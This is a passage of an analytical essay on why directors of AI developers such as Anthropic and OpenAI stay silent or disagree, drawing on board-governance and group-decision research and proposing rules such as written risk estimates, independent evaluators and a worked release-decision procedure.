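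Disputes look more common among directors who put their reasons in writing. The finance researchers Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen found about 1,100 resignation letters from 1994 to 2006 and traced 181 of them, about one in six, to a dispute, according to Gerdes's University of Alabama article *Boardroom Brawls*. Share prices fell significantly, on average, when the news came out, which gives companies a reason to say as little as possible. In *Upheaval in the boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) found that about half of the outside directors who publicly announced their resignations said they were busy, while the other half criticised the company.

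Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brings it under the same disclosure rule, so in principle the public would learn if one of its directors left over safety. The record so far suggests the public shouldn't rely on this. Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May, before the listing, and outsiders still have to guess why.

### Dissenters can lose their seats

In the model Warther (1998) presents in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, directors judge how well managers are doing, but managers can force out a director who opposes them. The directors therefore side with management in most votes, even when they have doubts.

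Suppose four of a board's seven directors privately think the chief executive should go, and removing him takes all four votes. One of them, Lind, values his removal at 10 points. If the attempt fails, she will lose her seat and some friendships, which she counts as a loss of 20. She thinks each of the other three is 85 percent likely to vote with her, so the attempt would succeed 61 percent of the time (0.85³). Her expected result is 0.614 × 10 − 0.386 × 20, or about −1.6, so she stays quiet. If the other three reason the same way, nobody votes against the chief executive and he keeps his job, even though most of the board wants to remove him. If Lind thought each of them was 90 percent likely to join her, her expected result would be about +1.9 and she would vote to remove him.

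A director who is unsure could ask her colleagues, but any of them might tell the chief executive, a risk the OpenAI directors took in 2023.

How much a dissenter has to fear from managers depends on who elects her, so a critic at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote, is more exposed than one elected by Anthropic's trust. Eckstein and Granov argue that other companies also see directors who resign in protest as troublemakers and avoid appointing them. They add that two Delaware rulings from 2013, Puda Coal and Fuqi, left directors unsure whether such a resignation could make them personally liable. That uncertainty could weaken the threat of resignation that gives a well-known director like Christiano some of his influence.

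Fear of managers can't be the whole explanation. The Israeli directors owed their seats to ministers, earned at most $350 a meeting, and in practice did not need good results to be reappointed. The chief executive could not sit on the board. The directors had little to lose by opposing the chief executive, but they hardly ever did so in a vote.

A more varied board would ease this problem if it gave the dissenter an ally. Two directors who both worry about safety can usually count on each other, as Kolter and Christiano perhaps can. A lone critic is worse off than Lind, because she knows her colleagues see the issue differently and would put the chance that they'd join her well below 85 percent. At an AI developer she also risks more than her seat, because the staff revolt at OpenAI showed directors that a chief executive may be able to leave and take the workforce along. The kind of reply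 that saved the Israeli budget would therefore be much more frightening there.

### Explaining a doubt takes effort

Directors may also keep disagreement to themselves because they dislike voting differently from their colleagues. *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2014) models a board whose members each know something the others don't, and for whom sharing it takes effort. In the model, the dislike of voting differently leads directors to ignore their own information when they vote. But it also gives them a reason to share that information beforehand, because a director who persuades her colleagues doesn't have to vote alone. Malenko concludes that open ballots, which increase the pressure to conform, can therefore be better than secret ones.

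Suppose Lind has noticed a worrying result in the appendix of a test report. If she explained it, she would have an even chance of persuading the board to hold the model back, which she values at 10 points. She counts the preparation and possible embarrassment as a loss of 6 points, so explaining would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 to her. She can avoid that loss by simply voting no in a secret ballot, so she says nothing and her colleagues outvote her.

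In an open ballot, she would lose 8 points by voting no alone. If she hasn't explained her doubt, she would rather vote yes against her own judgment and lose 4. Explaining it would be worth 5 − 6, minus 2 for the even chance that she loses those 4 points anyway, which comes to −3. This is better than −4, so she speaks.

The result reverses if explaining is much harder. If the director lost 8 points by explaining her doubt, she would say nothing under either system. In the open ballot she would also vote yes, so the other directors would not learn that she had a doubt.

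Directors of AI developers probably face serious difficulties of this kind. Sometimes only the staff who ran a test can explain an odd result, and secrecy prevents a director from checking her interpretation with an outside expert. Reyes, the retired hospital finance chief, would have to ask questions that might reveal how little she understood. A fast release schedule adds to the difficulty because Lind needs time even to find the appendix.

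Differences in outlook should encourage directors to speak up, since a director who cares more about the result has more reason to explain herself. If Lind valued holding the model back at 18 points, she would speak under either ballot even if she lost 8 points by explaining her view. Malenko likewise finds that some of the biases directors have can improve decisions by encouraging them to communicate. Differences in background, however, could discourage directors from speaking up, because a researcher has more to explain to a banker than to another researcher. A company that wants disagreement to surface might therefore do better with directors who share some technical knowledge but differ over risk than with directors who differ in both.

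### Eight meetings a year

Even directors who want to argue may not have time. A typical large American board has about ten members and meets about eight times a year, according to *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026). These numbers have hardly changed, while regulators, courts and investors have kept adding duties, from cybersecurity to climate risk. Directors may have to read hundreds of pages before a meeting. Shapira and colleagues conclude from interviews with board members and research on decision-making that overwhelmed directors rely more on mental shortcuts, including going along with the group, and put less effort into learning about unfamiliar subjects.

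They think that shared attention is now scarcer than information. Suppose a board meets for six hours and covers ten items, or 36 minutes each. If managers present for 20 of those minutes, ten directors share the remaining 16, about a minute and a half each. That is enough time to agree with a proposal, but too little for Lind to explain a test result, say how it changes her estimate of the danger, and answer Marsh's objection that attackers already have similar tools.

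A board that meets eight times a year goes about six and a half weeks between meetings. OpenAI's staff dismissed a warning about its agents and then resumed testing over ten days that could have fallen between two ordinary meetings. Boards now do more work between meetings through informal messages, but a director who objects in a private message hasn't raised the objection in front of her colleagues. At an AI developer, safety may also compete for time on the agenda with share sales, lawsuits and negotiations for computing power.

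More varied views make the shortage of time worse. If four directors each needed five minutes to explain a different objection to a proposal, they would use 20 minutes, more than the whole board had for discussion. The chair would then have a strong reason to settle the matter privately with the chief executive before the meeting. This is another reason to pair varied views with more of the directors' time, as Tallarita advised.

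### What executives tell their critics

Directors can disagree only about things they know, and a 2007 model by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira shows why chief executives may withhold information from them. A board both advises and supervises the chief executive, and it needs the same information for both jobs. A chief executive who reveals more gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to overrule them. In the model, chief executives reveal less to tougher boards, so shareholders can be better off with a somewhat friendly board that hears about problems than with a tough one that doesn't.

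A serious argument against seating critics on an AI company's board is that managers may tell the board less. Suppose a chief executive believes one director will treat every ambiguous test result as a reason for delay. Managers could stop bringing ambiguous results to the board, or run fewer of the tests that produce them. The board could then know less about the models than it did when its members agreed, and its most worried members would have less evidence to support their concerns.

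But this argument depends on the chief executive being free to choose what the board sees, and chief executives have less of that freedom where a committee must review each release and can refuse to decide until it has the data. Like the model of deadlock, it also covers only what shareholders gain, whereas a safety committee may accept worse business advice in exchange for stricter supervision. And friendliness doesn't guarantee candour. Toner's complaints about what Altman told the board concern events that began a year before the directors dismissed him, when they had taken no action against him.

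The model also suggests that a critic does the least damage if they argue hard but seldom want to overrule managers. A chief executive has less reason to hide bad news from such a director than from one who might use it to remove them or take over a decision. A director chosen for caution may not be able to promise that restraint, since a safety committee exists partly to overrule managers when the danger is large enough.

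### When the chief executive has an AI adviser

A later paper by Ferreira and Li, *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, revised August 2026), models how AI might change this bargain. A chief executive finds a potential deal and tries to assess it. Without AI, a newly hired chief executive gets it wrong half the time. She can then ask the board for help, but this reveals that she needed it, and a tough board will replace her. An AI system gives worse advice than the board, but she can ask it privately and at almost no cost.

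In a simplified version of the model, she asks the board only if the expected cost of being replaced is no more than the extra bonus she can expect from better advice:

π × L ≤ w × (b − k)

Suppose a chief executive who consults a tough board loses her job, which costs her $16 million, and that she earns a $10 million bonus for a correct assessment. When she can't solve a problem herself, the board gives her the right answer 80 percent of the time. Without AI, she will consult the board as long as the chance that it is tough is no higher than 50 percent. If an AI system can solve 40 percent of the problems she can't, the limit falls to 25 percent. Above that limit, the shareholders must appoint a friendlier board or accept that she will stop asking.

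An AI system that improves the chief executive's skills, without solving problems by itself, also gives her less reason to ask the board for help. It makes her more productive, so the company can motivate her with a smaller bonus, and the smaller bonus weakens her incentive to ask. With either kind of AI, the board supervises less and the chief executive is harder to remove. Ferreira and Li find that AI that replaces the board's advice lowers the company's value, while AI that makes the chief executive more capable can raise it overall.

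Directors can use AI too, but this recovers only part of the loss. In the example, if AI raised the board's chance of solving a problem from 80 to 95 percent, the limit would rise from 25 to about 34 percent. Even if the board were always right, the limit would be only 37.5 percent. To undo the effect completely, AI would have to improve directors' abilities considerably more than the chief executive's. In an article for the ECGI, a network of corporate-governance researchers, Ferreira calls this unlikely because chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors work part-time.

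No one has tested the model against data yet. It treats the board as a single person, so it can't show whether a divided board would fare worse than a united one. Its central assumption is that asking for help looks like weakness. That fits a doubtful acquisition better than a dangerous AI model, because a chief executive who brings a safety problem to the board may look responsible.

Executives probably have a larger advantage over directors at an AI developer than elsewhere, since they can use new models months before anyone outside the company. Directors may have only the released models, and secrecy presumably stops them from giving confidential papers to a competitor's system. A director who asks the company's model to summarise a safety report about that model is relying on the system she is supposed to check.

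AI could also make quiet directors more willing to speak. Reyes could put her basic questions to an AI system in private and bring a sharper one to the meeting, which would make it easier to explain a doubt. But the same help could make her too sure of herself. Ferreira and Li cite experiments in which people who had access to an AI answer mostly stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, were right less often and became more confident. A director who no longer admits she is confused is less likely to make managers explain a result properly.

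AI advisers may also give chief executives less reason to accept a varied board. Until now, a chief executive could put up with a sceptical director partly for the advice that only someone with a different background could give. If an AI system supplies much of that advice, the director mainly offers scepticism, and managers have less reason to tell such a director anything they don't have to.

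## Which rules and habits could reward open-minded debate?

Rules can make it easier for a director to speak up, but a board that argues more will not necessarily make better decisions. In most workplaces, disagreement is associated with slightly worse results. The exceptions are specific enough that a board could try to reproduce them.

### Arguing about the work and arguing about people

Psychologists who study teams usually ask members how often they disagree about the work (task conflict) and how much personal friction there is (relationship conflict), then compare the answers with the teams' performance. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, pooled 30 studies and found that teams with more of either kind of conflict tended to perform worse. Performance had a correlation of −0.23 with task conflict and −0.22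 with relationship conflict, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link. This contradicted what management textbooks taught by about 2000, that task conflict was mostly useful and only relationship conflict did damage.

In 2012 Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn repeated the analysis with 116 studies and put the figure for task conflict at −0.01. They found a slightly positive link among top management teams, the groups in this research that most resemble boards. Yuan, Yin and Sun have since updated that work with 268 samples in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*. They found −0.09 for task conflict, −0.28 for relationship conflict, −0.33 for disputes over how to organise the work, and −0.38 for struggles over status. Top management teams no longer did noticeably better than others.

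If conflict and performance both follow a bell curve, these numbers mean that of 100 teams with more task conflict than the median team, about 47 would perform better than the median. For relationship conflict the number would be about 41, and for status conflict about 38. On average, then, disagreement about the work is linked to slightly worse performance, while fighting over who matters most is linked to much worse performance.

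Results also vary widely around the average. Given the variation that Yuan and colleagues estimate, task conflict would go with better performance in about 38 percent of settings. One difference is that disagreement in those settings doesn't turn personal. De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation of −0.10 between task conflict and performance where task and relationship conflict were only weakly linked, and −0.35 where they were closely linked. Trust among members seems to weaken that link. Yuan and colleagues also found that task conflict did less harm in smaller teams. Studies that asked about debates and discussions, and avoided the word "conflict", reported correlations about 0.29 higher. Some of that difference may come from the wording, but it suggests that people can debate a lot without feeling that they are fighting.

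All of this evidence is correlational, and bad results also make people argue. For example, a board would argue more in the month after its company's AI agents attacked another company, but those arguments would not have caused the attack.

Disagreement about AI safety easily turns personal. When a director objects to releasing a model, managers can feel accused of recklessness, and their reply can sound as if they are calling the director a zealot. In 2023, Toner's criticism of OpenAI's record became a dispute about her right to publish it.

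Unlike most teams in these studies, boards meet a few times a year and produce only judgments. Daniel Forbes and Frances Milliken, in *Cognition and Corporate Governance* (1999), argued that a board's performance therefore depends heavily on effort norms, the directors' shared expectations about how much work each will put in. They expected disagreement over the substance of decisions to help a board do its job, but also to make directors like belonging to it less. They did not test this theory. If they are right, a company that recruits directors with different safety outlooks but lets them skim the board papers will make them like serving on the board less without helping it do its job.

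### What a dissenter adds, even a wrong one

Laboratory experiments can show cause and effect better than surveys. Many use a hidden profile, a decision in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18 percent when the facts were divided among members.

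In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student saw only part of the file, in which the three poorer candidates each had four strengths and two weaknesses and the best had three of each. Most students therefore initially preferred the wrong candidate. The experimenters asked for these preferences privately before forming the groups, so any disagreement within a group was real.

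| Starting preferences in the group | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had the full file | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right, mainly because it made people talk more. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, while unanimous groups took 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. One unanimous group mentioned no facts; its members exchanged preferences, saw that they agreed, and stopped. The results were almost the same whether one student disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

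The last finding suggests that a board may not need many factions, since a single director who disagrees can start the search for facts. But nearly three-quarters of the groups in which everyone started out wrong still chose badly. The students also knew that there was a correct answer, had to agree unanimously, and shared a chance of a prize if they found it. Directors deciding on a release have none of these advantages. In 1985, Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement, though Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the 1985 study's way of creating disagreement did not work well.

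### Assigned critics

A board whose members all agree could ask one of them to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether such a devil's advocate works as well as authentic dissent from someone who holds the view. She describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other people but were written in advance by the experimenters. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high sum. The experimenters told some participants that this was B's true opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

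In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of assigned devil's advocate, all using the same words. One advocate's personal view was unknown, one was known to believe the assigned position, and one was known to reject it. The authentic dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of them, judged by the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Even the advocate who believed the position did worse than the dissenter, so being assigned to argue a position seems to weaken the argument. The paper also reports that in an earlier comparison, the assigned advocate mostly led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

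Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. She also says a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others to think. This is probably the best experimental reason to seat directors who disagree, though her participants were judging a case for an experimenter, not running a company.

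Assigned criticism still seems better than none. Management researchers have compared three decision methods. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposes a plan and the other half attacks it. In dialectical inquiry, the other half must write a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. In the consensus method, everyone discusses the matter until they agree. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations than their average member would have produced alone, and that consensus groups did not. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions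 but took longer.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that these methods change the order and content of a meeting as well as adding a critic, so the benefit may come from the structure. A board whose directors already disagree could use the same structure without assigning anyone to play the critic. Directors who doubt a release could write the rival plan themselves, such as a release to 50 chosen customers, and list what would have to be true for it to be the better choice.

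### Directors who gained from dissent

Dissent does not always end a director's career. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao studied votes on the boards of Chinese listed companies from 2004 to 2012, when stock-exchange rules made individual dissent public. They compared directors voting on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain the results. Directors with more at stake in their careers were more likely to vote against management. Dissenters eventually received more outside opportunities and were less likely to be punished by regulators. Shareholders, lenders and regulators also reacted to the votes, which put pressure on the companies.

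This seems to contradict Eckstein and Granov's view that American companies avoid directors who resign in protest, but both can be true, because a director who votes no and stays is less alarming than one who resigns. Whether the dissent is public may matter more. A dissenting vote can't improve a director's reputation if nobody outside the room knows about it. Chinese directors also risked a regulator's penalty for approving something improper. Abler directors may both dissent more and get more job offers, so some of the apparent reward for dissent may be a reward for ability.

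AI companies keep their directors' votes secret, so the market for directors can't reward dissent. The people who decide whether to reappoint directors could reward it instead if they saw the record. At Anthropic, these would be the trustees, who could read why a director objected to a release and judge whether the reasons were good.

### Rules matched to obstacles

Each rule below removes a different reason that directors stay silent or debate poorly. Little is public about how the two companies with the best-documented boards run their board meetings, so they may already use practices they haven't disclosed.

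| Rule | Obstacle it removes | What is public at OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Directors write private estimates before discussion | They drift towards the first opinion they hear | No such practice, although Christiano has published estimates of his own |
| The chief executive speaks last | They hesitate to contradict a stated preference | Nothing on speaking order |
| Directors meet without managers | They fear the managers' reaction | No manager sits on either company's safety committee |
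| The safety committee has its own staff and budget | Part-time directors can't read and check everything | No sign of either |
| The minutes record dissent with reasons | Objections disappear after the vote | Nothing from the minutes |
| Pay and reappointment depend on preparation | Diligence earns a director nothing | No such link |
| Evaluators inside the company report to the board | Managers choose what directors see | Both companies' leaders signed an accord that covers an external auditor |

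Asking directors to write down their votes would encourage them to exchange preferences before facts, which is why the unanimous students failed. Directors could instead write down what they think is true, such as how likely a specific accident is, and leave out how they intend to vote. The chair would then open the discussion with the facts behind the widest gap between estimates. If all the estimates were close, the chair would know to slow down, perhaps by asking two directors to write the rival plan. Directors should sign their estimates because, in Malenko's model, people who can register a doubt anonymously have less reason to explain it.

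A rule that the chief executive speaks last does little to encourage debate if the papers for the meeting already contain a recommendation. The papers would have to describe two or three options and the evidence for each. The chief executive could answer factual questions throughout but give an opinion only after the directors had given theirs. The drawback is that the directors would have to wait to hear a useful judgment from the person who knows most about the company.

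Nasdaq requires the independent directors of listed companies to meet regularly without managers. Its exemption for controlled companies doesn't cover this rule, so Anthropic's directors now have to hold these meetings. Regular sessions are less likely than special ones to look like a plot. Each closed session should end with a list of questions for the managers to answer before any vote, so that directors hear the managers' side, which OpenAI's board left out in 2023.

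Staff would mostly save directors time. If the evidence for a release runs to 1,000 pages and a director reads a page in two minutes, reading it all takes 33 hours. A committee member with one day a week for the job would need a month. Two analysts could read it in a week and give the committee the 20 pages that matter most, including any test the managers' summary left out. But directors would then depend on the analysts' choices, which is better than relying on the managers' summary only if the committee hires the analysts and managers can't cut their budget.

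Some public bodies routinely record dissent with reasons. When the Federal Reserve's committee sets interest rates, it publishes the names of members who voted no and what they would have preferred. Delaware law rewards company directors for recording dissent in one case, by letting a director who opposed an unlawful dividend escape liability if the dissent is entered in the minutes. The reasons matter more than the vote because managers can act on them. If the minutes record that a director opposed a decision because no one had tested the model on hospital systems, managers can see which test is missing.

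Pay is harder to get right. Attendance is easy to count, but a director can attend every meeting without reading anything. Directors could assess each other once a year on whether they had read the evidence, explained objections early enough for others to answer them, and said so when an argument changed their minds. This comes close to the habits Tallarita wanted boards to reward. Directors might use the assessment to punish a colleague who annoyed them, so whoever reappoints directors should read the comments alongside the minutes. Any bonus should depend on the work and never on how a director voted.

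Evaluators who work inside the company but answer to the board would let directors check what the chief executive tells them. In the earlier example, 10 of every 100 models were flawed and the chief executive concealed 5 of them, so about 5.3 percent of the models he called sound were flawed. If evaluators independently found 60 percent of the concealed flaws, two flawed models would remain among the 92 still considered sound, or about 2.2 percent. Lind accepted at most 1 percent, so to satisfy her the evaluators would have to find more than four in five of the concealed flaws.

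Evaluators would need access to unreleased models and internal logs, and a contract that managers could not end. If they had to ask managers for access every year, they would have a reason to soften their criticism. An auditor who checks once a year whether a company follows its procedures would be useful, but wouldn't see a strange test result in the week it appeared.

### One release decision, step by step

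Suppose Lind, Marsh and Reyes are on a committee deciding whether to release a new model with strong hacking skills. Each privately writes down the chance that, within a year, someone will use it for a seriously damaging cyberattack that would not have happened without it. Marsh writes 1 percent, Lind 5 percent and Reyes 20 percent. All three would accept a risk of up to 3 percent, so an immediate vote would go two to one against release, and Marsh would leave thinking his colleagues were timid.

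The chair instead asks each of them to split the estimate into three questions. How likely are attackers to get past the safeguards? If they do, how likely is the model to give them abilities they lack today? If it does, how likely is an attack to do serious damage before defenders respond? Multiplying a director's three answers gives that director's estimate of the overall risk.

| Director | Attackers get past the safeguards | Model gives them new abilities | Attack does serious damage | Overall risk |
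|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Lind | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Reyes | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Marsh and Reyes nearly agree about the safeguards and about how well hospitals defend themselves. If Marsh accepted Reyes's answer on new abilities and kept his other two, his risk estimate would rise from 1 to 16 percent. The committee can therefore stop arguing about the first two questions. Marsh and Reyes then each give a reason the other had not known. Marsh says attackers can already buy tools nearly as good as this model. Reyes replies that the gangs who attacked her hospital were not skilled enough to use those tools, and that this model would do the skilled part for them.

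The directors agree on a three-week test. Twenty moderately skilled security testers would each try to break into a copy of a hospital network, ten using the model with its safeguards switched off and ten using the best tools already available. The result would count as positive if the first group succeeded at least twice as often. The directors agree that the test has a 90 percent chance of being positive if the model gives such people new abilities, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't.

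Before the test begins, they work out how much each result should change their estimates. A positive result is 4.5 times as likely if the model gives attackers new abilities as if it doesn't (0.9 ÷ 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4.5. Reyes's 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1, which would become 18 to 1, or about 95 percent. A negative result is an eighth as likely if the model gives attackers new abilities as if it doesn't (0.1 ÷ 0.8), so it would cut her odds to 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

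| Director | Overall risk now | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 1% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Lind | 5% | 13% | 0.8% |
| Reyes | 20% | 24% | 8% |

A positive test would change Marsh's vote, and the committee would hold the model back unanimously. If the test were negative, Lind would switch instead, and the committee would vote two to one to release the model. Reyes's estimate would still be above her limit, and she can say so in advance. A second negative test by a different team would lower her estimate to about 1.5 percent, as long as that team didn't repeat the first one's mistakes. By Lind's own estimates, the first test has a 66 percent chance of being negative, so managers who want to release the model have a good reason to pay for the test.

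The procedure would have worked less well if the directors had disagreed about the limit. If Marsh had been willing to accept a 5 percent risk, no test result could have changed his decision, because even a positive one would have put his estimate at only 3.8 percent. But the committee would at least have learned in the first hour that it was arguing about the limit, not the evidence.

### How the procedure could fail

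**Strategic estimates.** A director who wants a delay can write a number she doesn't believe. If the committee acted on the average, Reyes could write 60 percent and raise the average from 8.7 to 22 percent. The middle estimate removes this temptation because it stays at 5 percent whatever she writes above that. The three questions also help, because she would need figures such as 90, 90 and 74 percent to reach 60 percent and would have to defend each of them. The committee can also score smaller predictions. Before the test, Reyes's figures imply a 76 percent chance of a positive result and Marsh's imply about 24 percent, and the result will soon make one forecast look better than the other.

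Directors might also withhold facts that help the other side. The students choosing a pilot shared a prize, but Toma and Butera observe in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that group members often have reasons to compete as well as cooperate. A director who hopes to become chair, or who owes her seat to people with a strong view, may care more about winning the argument than finding the answer. Scoring her predictions would not reveal this, since she could predict accurately while keeping her best evidence to herself.

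**Ritual objections.** If a company praised or counted dissent, directors would raise a couple of mild objections to every release, managers would reply, and the minutes would give the impression of a healthy debate. The experiments on assigned critics suggest that this might be worse than no dissent at all, because people who hear an objection they don't take seriously may become more attached to their original view. The board could check once a year whether any objection had led to a new test, a changed condition or a different vote. If none had in twenty releases, either the managers' proposals were excellent or the objections were for show.

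A leaked note in which a director puts the risk of a serious attack at 20 percent, over their signature, would be news all over the world, and at a listed company it could move the share price. Directors who expect leaks will write with newspaper readers in mind, some trying to sound calm and others alarmed. Christiano keeps his personal statements separate from his work on the board, but a leaked committee paper would make his board work public too. Keeping few copies reduces the risk, but on a committee of five, at least five people could still talk.

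**Lawsuits.** Shareholders of a Delaware company with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes and some of the papers that directors received. After an accident, shareholders who sued would cite Reyes's 20 percent first. To claim that directors knowingly ignored a warning, they would need evidence of the warning, and the procedure would create a dated written record of it, so lawyers may reasonably advise a board to record less.

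The Boeing case shows the limits of that advice, since its directors were in trouble partly because they had so little evidence that they had discussed safety at all. Suppose the record shows that Reyes gave her estimate, the committee ordered a test, the test came back negative, and Lind explained why she was now voting for release. That is fairly good evidence of good faith, even if the release later goes wrong. An estimate on file with no sign that anyone had responded to it would be much worse. A board that adopts written estimates should therefore also write down its answer to each one before it votes.
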